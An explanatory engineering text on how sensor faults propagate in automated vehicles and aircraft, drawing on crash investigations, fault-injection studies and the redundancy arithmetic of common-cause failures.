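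A simple smoothing filter shows why short errors fade and long ones do not. At each step it takes 80% of its previous output and adds 20% of the new reading:

new output = 0.8 × previous output + 0.2 × new reading

If one distance reading is 10 metres too high, the output rises by only 2 metres and then falls back. If every reading is 1 metre too high, the output error reaches 0.89 metres after ten readings and keeps rising towards 1 metre. The filter also delays the output by four readings when the true value changes steadily. At ten readings a second, this delay is 0.4 seconds, nearly a third of the 1.3 seconds that the steering loop above can tolerate. Stronger smoothing suppresses spikes better but adds more delay.

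Adding readings up over time has a similar effect on brief errors. A speed reading that is wrong by 1 metre per second for a tenth of a second shifts the estimated position by only 10 centimetres. In Autoware, only 17.8% of errors got past a module that works this way. But a constant error of the same size adds a metre of position error every second.

*Tracking* applies the idea to objects by predicting where each one should be in the next frame. A tracker can keep an object on its list for a few frames if the detector misses it. It can also wait until an object has appeared several times before the car reacts to it. Ganiuly and colleagues tested a waiting rule like this together with limits on sudden changes in braking and a lower speed when detections became unstable. Together, these measures reduced both collision risk and false braking.

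Choosing how long to wait is difficult. In nearly three quarters of the runs with false emergency braking, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a 0.3-second wait would have prevented most of it. But when the obstacle is real, a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres during that wait. Tracking also has limits against a fault that keeps returning. The flashing lights still caused trouble when Feldman and colleagues added trackers to their detectors.

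Gan and colleagues add that the closed loop will usually correct a brief error that does reach the wheels. It cannot do so if the first wrong command has an irreversible effect.

### A threshold that switches mode

Automated vehicles operate in modes such as "cruise", "land" and "landed", each with its own rules. Software usually changes mode when a reading crosses a threshold. One false reading can therefore make the software apply the wrong rules, and small corrections in later readings may come too late.

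Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed this way at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg investigation, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone delivered a package to a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), its software cut power to all six propellers. Without thrust, a fall from that height takes about four seconds. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres). Nobody was hurt.

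The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the crashes to an incorrect altitude reading from new software. Its statement, quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025), said the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" as a result. Each drone used lidar to measure its height above the ground. The shutdown software then cut the motors, as it should after a landing, but the drones were still in the air.

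The false altitude and the software update are well established, but the role of rain is disputed. According to Bloomberg, which cites NTSB documents, the drones were flying in light rain, and the update had made their lidar more prone to false readings in rain. A raindrop close to the sensor can return an echo much as the ground does. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the board's final report records no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's entry, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update and does not mention rain.

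The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs on its underside, called *squat switches*, that the ground pushed in when the aircraft landed. The MK27 also used lidar, and one of Bloomberg's sources said the aircraft registered a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them.

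Amazon rejected this. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, called the reporting "misleading" and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor. The company has since added sensor inputs so that one false lidar reading cannot cause a crash, and the US aviation regulator approved changes to the altitude system in March 2025. Bloomberg's sources still seem to be right about the switches. Under the MK27's rule as they describe it, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors while both switches were open. A second lidar running the same update might well not have helped, since two drones failed within four minutes of each other.

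Switches alone are not enough, though, because the result depends on how the software combines them with other signals. An experimental passenger drone with squat switches, built by Aurora Flight Sciences, crashed in Manassas, Virginia, on 4 June 2019. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that its software registered a landing if either the switches closed or the aircraft recorded a sudden jolt. Vibration in flight was strong enough to count as a jolt, so the software set the lift motors to idle. The aircraft also had a radar altimeter, but the landing logic did not use it in that test configuration. Adding a sensor to an "either" rule adds another way to trigger a false landing, whereas a two-out-of-three rule requires two sensors to be wrong at the same time.

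Checking each reading against recent ones would have helped in both cases. A drone that was at 66 metres a moment ago cannot be on the ground now. The error is harder to catch this way if the false altitude falls slowly enough to look like a normal descent.

None of these accounts identifies a learned component as the cause. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the MK30 crashes to an "AI malfunction", but the published findings are evidence only of a false altitude reading and a software update. The MK30 does use computer vision for other tasks, which may explain why the entry attributes the crashes to AI.

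The 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 followed the same pattern with conventional automation. The Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a reading of −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) found that the altimeter system had classed this reading as correct, so the fault was silent. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only after a recognised error. It entered "retard flare", a mode meant for the last 27 feet before touchdown, and reduced thrust to idle.

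The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold it on its path, which hid the loss of thrust for a time. According to a Dutch Safety Board (2010) summary, the pilots also had less reason to be suspicious because the aircraft had joined its descent path from above, where low thrust is normal. Their displays showed the falling speed and the raised nose, but the pilots did not react until a stall warning at 460 feet.

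The first officer then pushed the throttles forward. The captain took over, which probably interrupted this, and the autothrottle pulled them back again. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning began, too late to recover, and nine people died. Boeing and many airlines already knew of problems with this altimeter system but had not considered them a safety problem, because other crews had always coped.

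### Drifting out of the training data

A learned component can make its own errors grow, because each wrong command may bring the vehicle into a situation that was rare in training. Guan and colleagues describe this for cars that imitate human drivers. The best-studied case in aviation is TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers a small aircraft along a runway using a camera on its right wing. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) examines it in a flight simulator. The camera worked perfectly in every test, so any vision errors came from the network misinterpreting undamaged images.

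TaxiNet is partly learned and partly hand-written. A neural network estimates two quantities from each image: the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres, and its heading error θ in degrees. A fixed formula then sets the turn rate:

u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

This rule has much the same form as the car's steering rule. If the network's heading estimate were always off by 1 degree, the aircraft would settle 0.44/0.74 ≈ 0.6 metres from the centreline, which is harmless with 10 metres of runway on each side. The dangerous errors are larger and change with the aircraft's position.

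To find them, Chakraborty and Bansal used *reachability analysis*, which computes every starting state from which the aircraft will eventually leave the runway. The method has three steps.

1. Divide the possible states into a grid. Theirs had 101 distances from the centreline, 101 positions along the runway and 101 headings, about a million combinations.
2. At each grid point, have the simulator draw the camera's image, pass it to the network and apply the steering formula. This gives the direction in which the aircraft will move from that state.
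3. Work backwards in time from the states that are already off the runway. Each state gets a value V, the smallest margin to the runway edge at any point on the path ahead.

The margin in a given state is 10 − |p| metres, which is zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The calculation uses the rule that

V now = the smaller of the margin now and V a moment later

For instance, if an aircraft is 4 metres from the edge now but the next state it reaches has a V of −1, its current state also has a V of −1. Applying the rule repeatedly, backward from the edge, identifies every state that leads there. All states with V at or below zero form the *backward reachable tube*, the set of unsafe starting states.

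The method saves time because it calls the network only once for each grid point, whereas simulating a complete run from every point would call it at each moment of the run. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, and the simulations would have taken an estimated 67.5 days. The team also repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of p and θ. Some starts were unsafe even then, because the aircraft was too close to the edge and pointed outwards. Any other starts that were unsafe with the network's estimates were due to the network.

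Many of these were near the edges of the runway. An aircraft close to the edge and pointing away from the centre captures little of the runway in its camera image. The network's estimates were particularly poor there, and the resulting commands could take the aircraft further out, where even less of the runway was in view. The unsafe region was also larger on the right side. With the camera on the right wing, an aircraft to the right of the centreline gets a narrower view of the runway.

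In another failure, the network mistook a painted marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. From a starting point 110 metres along the runway, it steered the aircraft towards the marking and off the runway. When the team covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch in the images, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same point at night, because the marking was too dark to detect. But from a start near the left edge, 190 metres along, the aircraft left the runway at night because the network could not detect the centreline. Random testing needed an average of 145 simulated runs to find the marking failure once.

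The results hold only for one simulated runway, and a grid can miss a failure that falls between its points. The computation grows quickly with finer grids and extra variables. For an indoor robot with five state variables, the same method needed about 24 million grid points and 6.5 days. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a second neural network that learns to approximate V. This let them cover morning, evening and night under clear and overcast skies in a single calculation, but it also made the boundary of the unsafe set a learned estimate. They used the failures they found to train a warning system and to improve TaxiNet.

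Both studies judge an estimate by where the aircraft ends up, since an error that is harmless at the centreline can be disastrous at the edge. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) applies this test to cars, using published object detectors moved to vehicles other than those they were trained for. It fed the detections to two planners, PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner, which is learned. Each planner drove in simulation for 16 seconds at a time. R2R, a correction method that adapts a detector to its new vehicle, helped PDM-Closed with all three detectors tested, mainly by reducing collisions, but helped Diffusion Planner with only two. When both planners received the true positions of the objects in view, PDM-Closed completed 89.7% of the drives without a failure and Diffusion Planner only 56.8%, so much of the learned planner's trouble was not caused by faulty perception.

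## Testing a system by injecting faults

Calculations like those for the steering loop show how a fault could reach the controls. To find out how a particular vehicle responds, engineers use *fault injection*, which means deliberately introducing a fault and recording how the system behaves. They run the system with and without the fault and compare the results. Their conclusion can depend on which faults they choose, how severe they make them, where they run the test, what they measure and how they interpret the difference.

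### Choosing faults, severities and measures

To test a fault from the fault list, engineers usually apply a *perturbation*, a controlled change to the sensor data that imitates the fault, rather than break a real sensor. They need a scale for the perturbation's strength. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation*, by Matos and colleagues, bases its scale on the noise of a healthy sensor. A good lidar may misplace a point by up to 2% of its distance, so the team defined errors of 2% to 10% as severe. Many perturbation libraries instead number their levels from 1 to 5, and level 3 fog is not necessarily as likely or as harmful as level 3 blur.

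A fault-injection test needs a run without the fault as much as a run with it. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading end-to-end driving models on 269 turns in photorealistic simulations, with no faults. Models that turn correctly on recorded data passed 36% of these turns on average, and the best passed 68%. If one of these models missed a turn with a smeared lens, the smear might not be the cause.

Measures designed for ranking healthy systems can mislead in a fault test. Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark, consists of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) sets out its main measure, the driving score, which is the average over all routes of

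percentage of route completed × product of the penalties

Colliding with a vehicle carries a penalty factor of 0.60 and running a red light 0.70, so a car that completes a route with one of each scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. A car that loses its camera halfway and stops safely scores 50 if it has no other penalties, while one that hits another vehicle and finishes the route scores 60. A fault test should rank the safe stop higher, so collisions need a separate count.

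The same benchmark also has a comfort measure. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) compared eight models and found that this measure mostly tracked how long a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97. A car immobilised by a fault would therefore score well on comfort.

### Where to run the test

| Test level | What happens | What it can show | What it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
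| Recorded data | Software processes altered copies of stored data | Wrong outputs | Where those outputs would take the vehicle | Computer time |
| Simulation | A virtual vehicle drives on altered data | Collisions, including in situations too dangerous to stage | Sensor and vehicle behaviour that the simulator leaves out | Building and checking the models |
| Vehicle hardware | The vehicle's own computers replay altered recordings | Delays and overload | Where the vehicle would have gone | Access to the hardware |
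| Real vehicle | Software alters live data while the vehicle moves | Actual driving | Anything too dangerous or too rare to stage | Staff, safety measures, months of calendar time |

Of the four levels, only simulation and real-vehicle tests run in a closed loop. Engineers usually start with the cheap levels and test only the most interesting cases on the road. This saves a lot of money, but it works only if engineers find the right cases at the cheap levels.

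The same levels exist in aviation. The TaxiNet experiments ran in a flight simulator, and NASA simulated damage to an F-15 in flight with a crew on board.

### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied the same perturbations to recorded data, to the vehicle's hardware and to a moving car, so their results directly show how well cheaper tests predict more expensive ones. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at a constant 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking the lane.

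It ran two systems. One was an end-to-end network that turns a front-camera image into a steering command. Its design follows the 2016 DAVE-2 network, and the team trained it on about 292,000 images from 150 drives. The other was Autoware Mini, a modular lidar system that finds obstacles with a geometric rule that groups neighbouring points, so its perception has no learned component.

The 41 camera perturbations cover noise, blur, weather, distortion, colour changes and overlaid patterns, each at five severities. Some, such as dirt-like splatter, resemble real faults, while others, such as zigzag lines across the image, mainly test how easily the network makes errors. The 31 lidar perturbations include weather, missing beams, misalignment and noise, each at three severities.

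**Recorded data.** The team first altered a 128-second recording of 3,840 images and 640 lidar point clouds. For the camera network, they compared the steering command for each altered image, s′, with the network's own command for the clean image, s, and took the mean squared error:

MSE = average of (s′ − s)²

The commands are steering-wheel angles in radians, so an MSE of 0.10 means a typical deviation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees, and an MSE of 0.80 means about 51 degrees. For the lidar system, the metric was *retention*, the percentage of the originally detected objects that the software still detected after the perturbation.

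**Vehicle hardware.** Next they checked whether the car's computers could apply each perturbation fast enough, which meant less than 33 milliseconds per camera image and less than 200 milliseconds per lidar point cloud. The camera fog effect took 288 milliseconds, and two detailed snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. Five camera and 11 lidar perturbations were too slow, which left 36 camera and 20 lidar perturbations for use on the road.

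**On the road.** For each remaining perturbation, the team began at the highest severity and tried lower ones only if the car failed. They sorted the failures into five types:

- *Erratic start*: the steering swings so violently at the outset that the run cannot begin.
- *Understeer*: the car turns too little in a bend and drifts outwards.
- *Oversteer*: the car turns too much and leaves its path sharply.
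- *Out of road*: the car gradually drifts out of its lane on a straight.
- *Collision*: the car hits a fixed obstacle, such as a parked car.

They also measured how far the car strayed sideways from its normal path and how much the steering command jumped from one frame to the next, which they call jitter.

Fifteen of the 36 camera perturbations and 16 of the 20 lidar perturbations each caused at least one failure. It was often surprising which perturbations caused failures, given the results on recorded data.

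| Perturbation | Average result on recorded data | Result on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera: pixelation | MSE 0.10 | Oversteer at severity 5, after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter | MSE 0.10 | Collision at severity 5, after 96% of the route |
| Camera: raindrops | MSE 0.80 | Route completed at severity 5 |
| Camera: contrast equalisation | MSE 0.65 | Route completed at severity 5, with the worst jitter of all |
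| Lidar: point thinning, 3D-Corruptions-AD version | 96.7% retention | Collisions at severities 2 and 3 |
| Lidar: point thinning, MultiCorrupt version | 73.9% retention | Route completed at severity 3 |

The contrast between pixelation and raindrops remains at the severities with the largest errors, where pixelation reached an MSE of only 0.39 and raindrops 1.88, so averaging over severities does not explain it. A car can also complete a run while driving well off its normal path. With the artificial raindrops, it was 1.1 metres off on average.

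The two versions of point thinning, which removes points from the cloud, come from different software libraries. One preserved nearly all detections but still led to collisions, while the car avoided a collision with the other even though a quarter of detections were lost.

Part of the reason is that MSE ignores the direction and order of the errors. Suppose the steering is wrong by 0.3 radians in every image. If the error alternates between left and right, the wheel trembles but the car goes roughly straight, whereas a constant error to the left makes the car turn. The MSE is 0.09 in both cases. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and 2.8 metres between the axles, the constant error would move the car about 1.4 metres sideways over 20 metres of road if nothing corrected it.

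Retention also ignores false detections, because it counts only how many real ones survive. Random noise on the lidar points usually left more than 90% of the detections in place, yet three of these perturbations made the car fail at every severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that brief gaps in detection are another cause. The software detected nearby vehicles in at least 94% of frames during the successful runs, but during some drives it briefly lost vehicles and then detected them again, which an average over the whole drive doesn't show.

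The team measured the mismatch with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with road failures was 0.56 for recorded-data MSE and 0.40 for lost lidar detections. The team also found no overlap between the five worst camera cases in each ranking. That result is weaker than it sounds because, if a case had only one run, its failure rate is either 0 or 1, so dozens of cases tie for worst and any choice of five is arbitrary.

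A large error on recorded data was still a good reason to expect failures on the road. Six of the camera perturbations tested on the road had an average MSE above 1.0, and all six caused failures. Nine of the other 30 also caused failures, so a small error on recorded data was a poor reason to skip the road test.

These results come from one street, one speed and one car. The network is small by current standards, and it had trained on the street where the team tested it. A newer end-to-end model might behave quite differently.

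The small number of runs is the more serious limit. The team made 119 road runs with injected perturbations, roughly one for each combination of perturbation and severity. If a car fails each run with probability p, it passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 5% criterion, a single pass is compatible with a failure probability as high as 95%, and five passes with one as high as 45%. Ruling out anything above 5% takes 59 passes. The two versions of point thinning might rank in the opposite order if the team repeated the runs.

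The procedure also assumes that if a car passes at the highest severity, it would pass at the lower ones. This assumption isn't always safe, because an edge-detection filter produced larger steering errors at low severities than at high ones, but the driving test used only the strongest version. The paper describes 41 camera perturbations but counts 42 in its results, and its text and table differ on which severities of some lidar perturbations failed. The figures above follow the table, which fits the stated procedure.

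Artificial faults may also be easier for a system to handle than real ones. In a later experiment on training for robustness, real raindrops stopped the original network in all three of its runs, though these runs covered a longer stretch of the street than those with artificial raindrops.

### Taking sensors away in simulation

Matos and colleagues asked which sensors a car can do without. They connected Autoware, a larger system related to the lidar system above, to the CARLA simulator and had it drive a van through a town. The route included a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a junction without signals. In each run, a sensor either stopped sending data or became severely noisy at one of five points on the route, and the fault lasted until the end. Five sensor outputs, two faults and five starting points gave 50 runs. The team then repeated the noisy-gyroscope runs 25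 times because the outcomes varied.

| Sensor output | No data | Severe noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lidar | 5 collisions in 5 runs | Van stopped in all 5 runs |
| Gyroscope (rate of turn) | All 5 runs completed | 17 collisions, 6 lane or route departures and 7 timeouts in 30 runs |
| Accelerometer | All 5 runs completed | All 5 runs completed |
| Orientation | All 5 runs completed | All 5 runs completed |
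| Satellite position | All 5 runs completed | All 5 runs completed |

Losing lidar data was worse than receiving bad data. The noise made the van stop, which kept it from hitting anything. When the lidar stopped sending data, the van drove on until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. Even a simple timer can detect this failure, but nothing in this configuration stopped the van in time.

With the gyroscope, by contrast, noisy readings did more harm than missing ones. Autoware estimates its position and heading with a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the vehicle's motion and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. If gyroscope readings are missing, the filter works without them, and frequent matches between the lidar data and a map keep the heading accurate. If the readings are noisy, the filter still uses them, and the heading becomes inaccurate between matches. Both the filter and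 the map matching are hand-written algorithms.

The team concluded that lidar and gyroscope faults were critical and that the van tolerated satellite and accelerometer faults. That conclusion holds for the route tested, but it doesn't show that the van can do without satellite navigation. The town had plenty of buildings for the lidar to match against the map, and the team notes that the satellite position may matter more on an open highway.

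The choice of faults also made a "tolerated" result more likely. The injected noise averaged zero, so its errors largely cancelled out over time. The study did not test faults whose errors don't cancel out, such as a constant accelerometer bias or a spoofed position. It also left out cameras, because they did not work in the version of Autoware it used.

### Searching for harmful combinations

A smear on the lens that is harmless on an empty road may be disastrous when a pedestrian steps out. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that failures under quite different perturbations clustered at the same few places on their street, which hints that the situation matters. Engineers cannot test every size and position of smear in every situation, and if they sample at random, they waste most runs on cases where nothing goes wrong.

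Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. Tian and colleagues built a tool called FADE that does this for Baidu Apollo, a driving system that processes camera and lidar data with separate neural networks and then combines the results. For one fault in one traffic scenario, FADE works like this:

1. Run the scenario without the fault. If the car breaks a safety rule anyway, discard the scenario.
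2. Create four random versions of the fault. For rain on the lens, for example, they differ in the length, angle and transparency of the streaks.
3. Run the scenario with each version. Score it by how much closer the car came to a collision than in the fault-free run, and by how far its path deviated.
4. Combine the settings of the best versions, change some of them at random, and run the scenario again.
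5. Stop when the best four versions stay the same for three generations.

Suppose the fault-free car always had at least 4 seconds to a possible collision. A smear that cuts this to 3 seconds causes no accident, but it scores higher than one that changes nothing, so the search tries more smears like it. The search is a *genetic algorithm*, so called because it imitates breeding and selection.

The team ran each fault in 100 scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times. A fault counted as harmful in a scenario if more than five of its versions caused a violation, so each result is effectively a number of scenarios out of 100.

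| Fault | Average number of violations |
| --- | --- |
| Lidar turned out of position | 95.0 |
| Electromagnetic interference with lidar | 87.4 |
| Lidar beam loss | 60.8 |
| Broken camera lens | 34.2 |
| Camera overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera colour shift | 9.4 |
| Camera turned out of position | 0.6 |
| Mist on the camera lens | 0.2 |

A misaligned lidar caused Apollo much more trouble than a misaligned camera. Apollo takes distances from its lidar, which can compensate for a misaligned camera, but the camera cannot compensate for a misaligned lidar. A car that steers by cameras alone may therefore not tolerate a misaligned camera as well as Apollo did. The colour shift caused errors at traffic lights, where a red tint made Apollo stop at green lights and a yellow tint made it read yellow lights as green.

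Random sampling with the same number of fault versions found considerably fewer violations. Matos and colleagues report a bigger gap for DriveFI, an earlier tool from NVIDIA researchers. DriveFI found hundreds of safety-critical faults within hours, whereas weeks of random injection found few or none.

A guided search looks for the worst version of each fault. The figure of 95 for a turned lidar therefore means that some versions of the fault cause trouble in nearly every scenario. It doesn't measure how often a lidar gets knocked that far. The figure also depends on the range of settings the search may explore.

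"Violation" is also a broad term in FADE, covering speeding, obstructing others and failing to reach the destination as well as collisions. If a car detected a bad lidar and stopped, FADE would count that as a violation, whereas Matos and colleagues classed the same behaviour as failing safely.

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They stuck paper on the lens, scattered confetti on it, shifted or turned the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. Cardboard boxes represented people and cars. For each fault they chose ten violations from the simulations, and they repeated the selection five times. On average they reproduced 60% of the violations for a covered lens, 62% for confetti, 80% for a displaced lidar, 82% for a turned lidar and 92% for strong light hitting both sensors.

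The agreement is decent, especially for lidar. But all the selected cases had failed in simulation, so the experiment measures only false alarms. To measure how many dangerous faults the simulator misses, the team would also have had to road-test some cases that looked harmless in simulation.

### Injecting errors after perception

Engineers can also skip the sensors and alter the list of objects that the planner receives. This lets them study how much harm each kind of perception error causes separately from how often it occurs, which a full test mixes together. It also needs much less computation, because the simulator does not have to produce realistic images.

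Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction where a car with a hand-written controller had to find a gap in traffic from the left. They injected errors into the object list in about half of the runs. About 1 in 100 of the fault-free runs ended in a collision. The table compares the odds of a collision in the runs with injected errors with the odds in the fault-free runs.

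| Error in the object list | Odds of a collision, relative to no error |
| --- | --- |
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 |
| A whole sector of the view missing | 4.9 |
| All vehicles rotated by a fixed angle | 2.5 |
| A vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Information 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 |
| Distances scaled by a random factor | 1.5 (could be chance) |

Missing objects did the most harm, which fits the earlier finding that a disappearing car caused more crashes than a phantom one. The size of the ratios is less informative because, in many of the runs, the team gave a "permanent" error a 1% to 50% chance of occurring at all. Most of those runs probably contained no error, so the ratios understate its effect.

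The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres when the injection module was on. Oddly, the paper's statistics imply that this drop was nearly the same whether an error had a 1% or a 50% chance of occurring. Something else may have differed between the two sets of runs, so the comparison between types of error is more trustworthy than the comparison with the fault-free runs.

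Real detectors also make errors in patterns. They may place a whole row of parked cars too far away or report the same van twice. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reproduce such patterns. Given the true positions of everything in a scene, the network generates a list of detections containing the kinds of mistakes a particular detector would make. The team then searched among the mistakes that the detector might plausibly make for those most likely to cause a learned planner to choose a path that leads to a collision.

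They tested the planner on real traffic scenes from the nuScenes dataset, using imitations of three camera-based detectors. For BEVFormer, one of the three, typical errors led to a planned collision in 3.36% of scenes. The rate rose to 4.47% when the search could move up to one standard deviation away from typical errors, 5.27% with two, and 6.20% with three, an increase of 85%. The increases for the other two detectors were 65% and 75%. The planner's usual mistake was to brake or accelerate suddenly, for example by pulling away in stationary traffic.

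The harmful errors were no larger than the detector's usual ones. They did harm because of how they happened to be arranged, so a check that looks only for large errors would miss them. But the test used recorded scenes and counted a "collision" whenever the planner's path for the next three seconds crossed another road user's. A moving car would have received new detections and planned again well before the three seconds were up. The planner was also a simple prototype, so the study is better evidence that this weakness exists than of how often it would cause a crash.

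### End-to-end models with degraded cameras

An end-to-end model may have no object list to alter, so engineers must degrade its camera images or delay its output and then let it drive. For *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in 1,085 closed-loop runs on Bench2Drive. They also ran tests on recorded data and made trips with a real vehicle.

SimLingo, one of the leading models on the benchmark, collided on 80% to 90% of routes when it had too little time to respond and its output came late, even though the images it received were perfect. A test on recorded data would not have revealed the problem, because the playback pauses until the model responds.

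The team also used recorded images to compare a narrower view with a coarser one. Cropping the image to 75% of its width and height left 56% of the pixels, as did shrinking the whole image by the same factor, but cropping changed the planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much. Six of the seven models tested handled an image with a ninth of the original pixels better than one that had lost 19% of them at the edges. In closed loop, a moderate crop led to more collisions for SimLingo and another model, TCP. This suggests that a camera fault that removes part of the view is worse than one that reduces sharpness overall. FADE's low count for mist on the lens also supports this, though its blur fault caused violations in 25 of 100 scenarios.

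Some tests corrupt sensor data throughout a route, which is harder to handle than a brief disturbance. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes closed-loop runs in which the camera, the lidar or both deliver corrupted data in every frame. Each condition covers the full set of routes three times.

A model's score after losing its camera should be compared with the score of a model that never had one. On NAVSIM, a recorded-data benchmark scored out of 100, Huang and colleagues list a score of 65.5 for a simple network that receives only the car's own motion and 91.2 for the best camera-based model. A model that dropped to 70 after losing its camera might therefore seem robust while driving hardly better than one that never had a camera. Closed-loop driving shows the difference more clearly. *Driving on Memory*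 (2026) presents a model that drives from stored memory without cameras. On Bench2Drive, it did much better than other camera-free models but remained far behind a camera-based one.

The real-vehicle trips confirm that a high benchmark ranking does not guarantee that a model will work on a particular car. The two models with the highest scores ran too slowly on the vehicle's computer, and neither completed a trip. A lower-ranked model needed a view that the factory camera did not provide, but it passed four of five trips after the team added another camera. Huang and colleagues then trained a model further on local data. Its results on recorded data improved, but it did not pass the closed-loop check, so they withheld it.

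## Choosing redundant sensors and combining their readings

When a fault test shows that losing one sensor ends in a collision, engineers can add another source of the same information, which they call *redundancy*. They must choose what kind of source to add and what the software should do when the sources disagree. Mistakes in either choice have contributed to airliner accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the same thing, but its software moved the tail using readings from one without checking them against the other. An Airbus A330 had three such sensors and still acted on false readings from one.

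### What to add

The simplest addition is a duplicate of the existing sensor. Its readings have the same form and precision, so software can compare them directly. A duplicate helps when only one unit fails, for example because of an ageing laser or a loose connector. It helps little when the cause affects both units, such as fog, a bug in their shared software or a mistake a workshop makes on both.

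A backup sensor of a different kind is less likely than a duplicate to fail for the same reason as the original. Radar, for example, can still detect a car in fog that hides it from the camera and the lidar. But readings from different kinds of sensors are harder to compare. Software first has to match each radar echo to an object in the camera image, and it can match them incorrectly.

Engineers can also do without new hardware and use a *model-based substitute*, which calculates the missing value from other measurements and known physics. An aircraft that has lost its pitot tubes can estimate its airspeed this way. In steady level flight, lift equals weight:

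½ρv²S × k(α − α₀) = W

Here ρ is air density, v airspeed, S the wing area and W the weight. The wing produces no lift at the angle of attack α₀, and k is the rate at which lift grows above that angle. In level flight, α is the pitch attitude plus a fixed offset, and the inertial unit measures attitude without an air probe. The only unknown is then v, which is proportional to 1/√(α − α₀).

Suppose an aircraft's wing produces no lift at an angle of attack of −2 degrees, and the aircraft normally cruises at 230 metres per second with an angle of 2.5 degrees. If it is flying level at the same height and weight but with an angle of 4.5 degrees, its speed must be 230 × √(4.5/6.5) ≈ 191 metres per second. Ice in the pitot tube cannot affect this result, because the calculation doesn't use the tube's current reading.

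The estimate is rough, though. An error of half a degree in the angle or 10% in the weight changes the cruise figure by about 5%. The formula also fails in turns and turbulence, and it needs a steady speed, with thrust balancing drag. Pilots use the same physics through tables that list the pitch and thrust settings for a given speed. In its review of the 737 MAX, the FAA (2022) describes a revised checklist that lets crews identify a reliable airspeed reading without these tables, because looking them up adds to the workload.

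If a car's gyroscope fails, the car can similarly calculate its rate of turn from wheel speed and steering angle, as long as the tyres don't slip.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a vehicle has three identical sensors, each with a probability of 0.001 of failing in any given hour, and that it needs two correct readings. If the sensors fail independently, any of three pairs could fail in the same hour, so the probability is about

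3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or 3 in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a *common-cause fault*, such as ice, that disables all three at once. These have a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 per hour. Independent pairs add 3 × 0.00095² ≈ 0.0000027. The total is about 5 in 100,000, nearly 18 times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for 95% of it.

Shared failures can matter even when they make up far less than 5% of all failures. If β is the shared fraction and p is each sensor's failure probability, a shared failure becomes more likely than two independent failures once βp exceeds roughly 3p², or β exceeds roughly 3p. In this example, that threshold is only 0.3%. Adding a fourth or even a tenth copy of the sensor would not reduce the 5 in 100,000 probability of a shared failure.

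The same numbers show how a third sensor helps. The table is based on the assumptions that every fault is silent and that a shared cause gives all sensors the same wrong value. Sensors that fail separately give different values, so the software detects the disagreement.

| Arrangement | Wrong value reaches the controls, per hour | Function switches off, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 100 in 100,000 | 0 |
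| Two sensors, compared | 5 in 100,000 | 190 in 100,000 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | 5 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 100,000 |

Adding a second sensor makes a wrong command much less likely, but the function switches off whenever either sensor fails. A third sensor keeps the function running after a single failure but barely reduces the risk of a wrong command any further. To lower that risk, engineers have to reduce the fraction of failures that the sensors share, which is the main reason to use different kinds of sensor.

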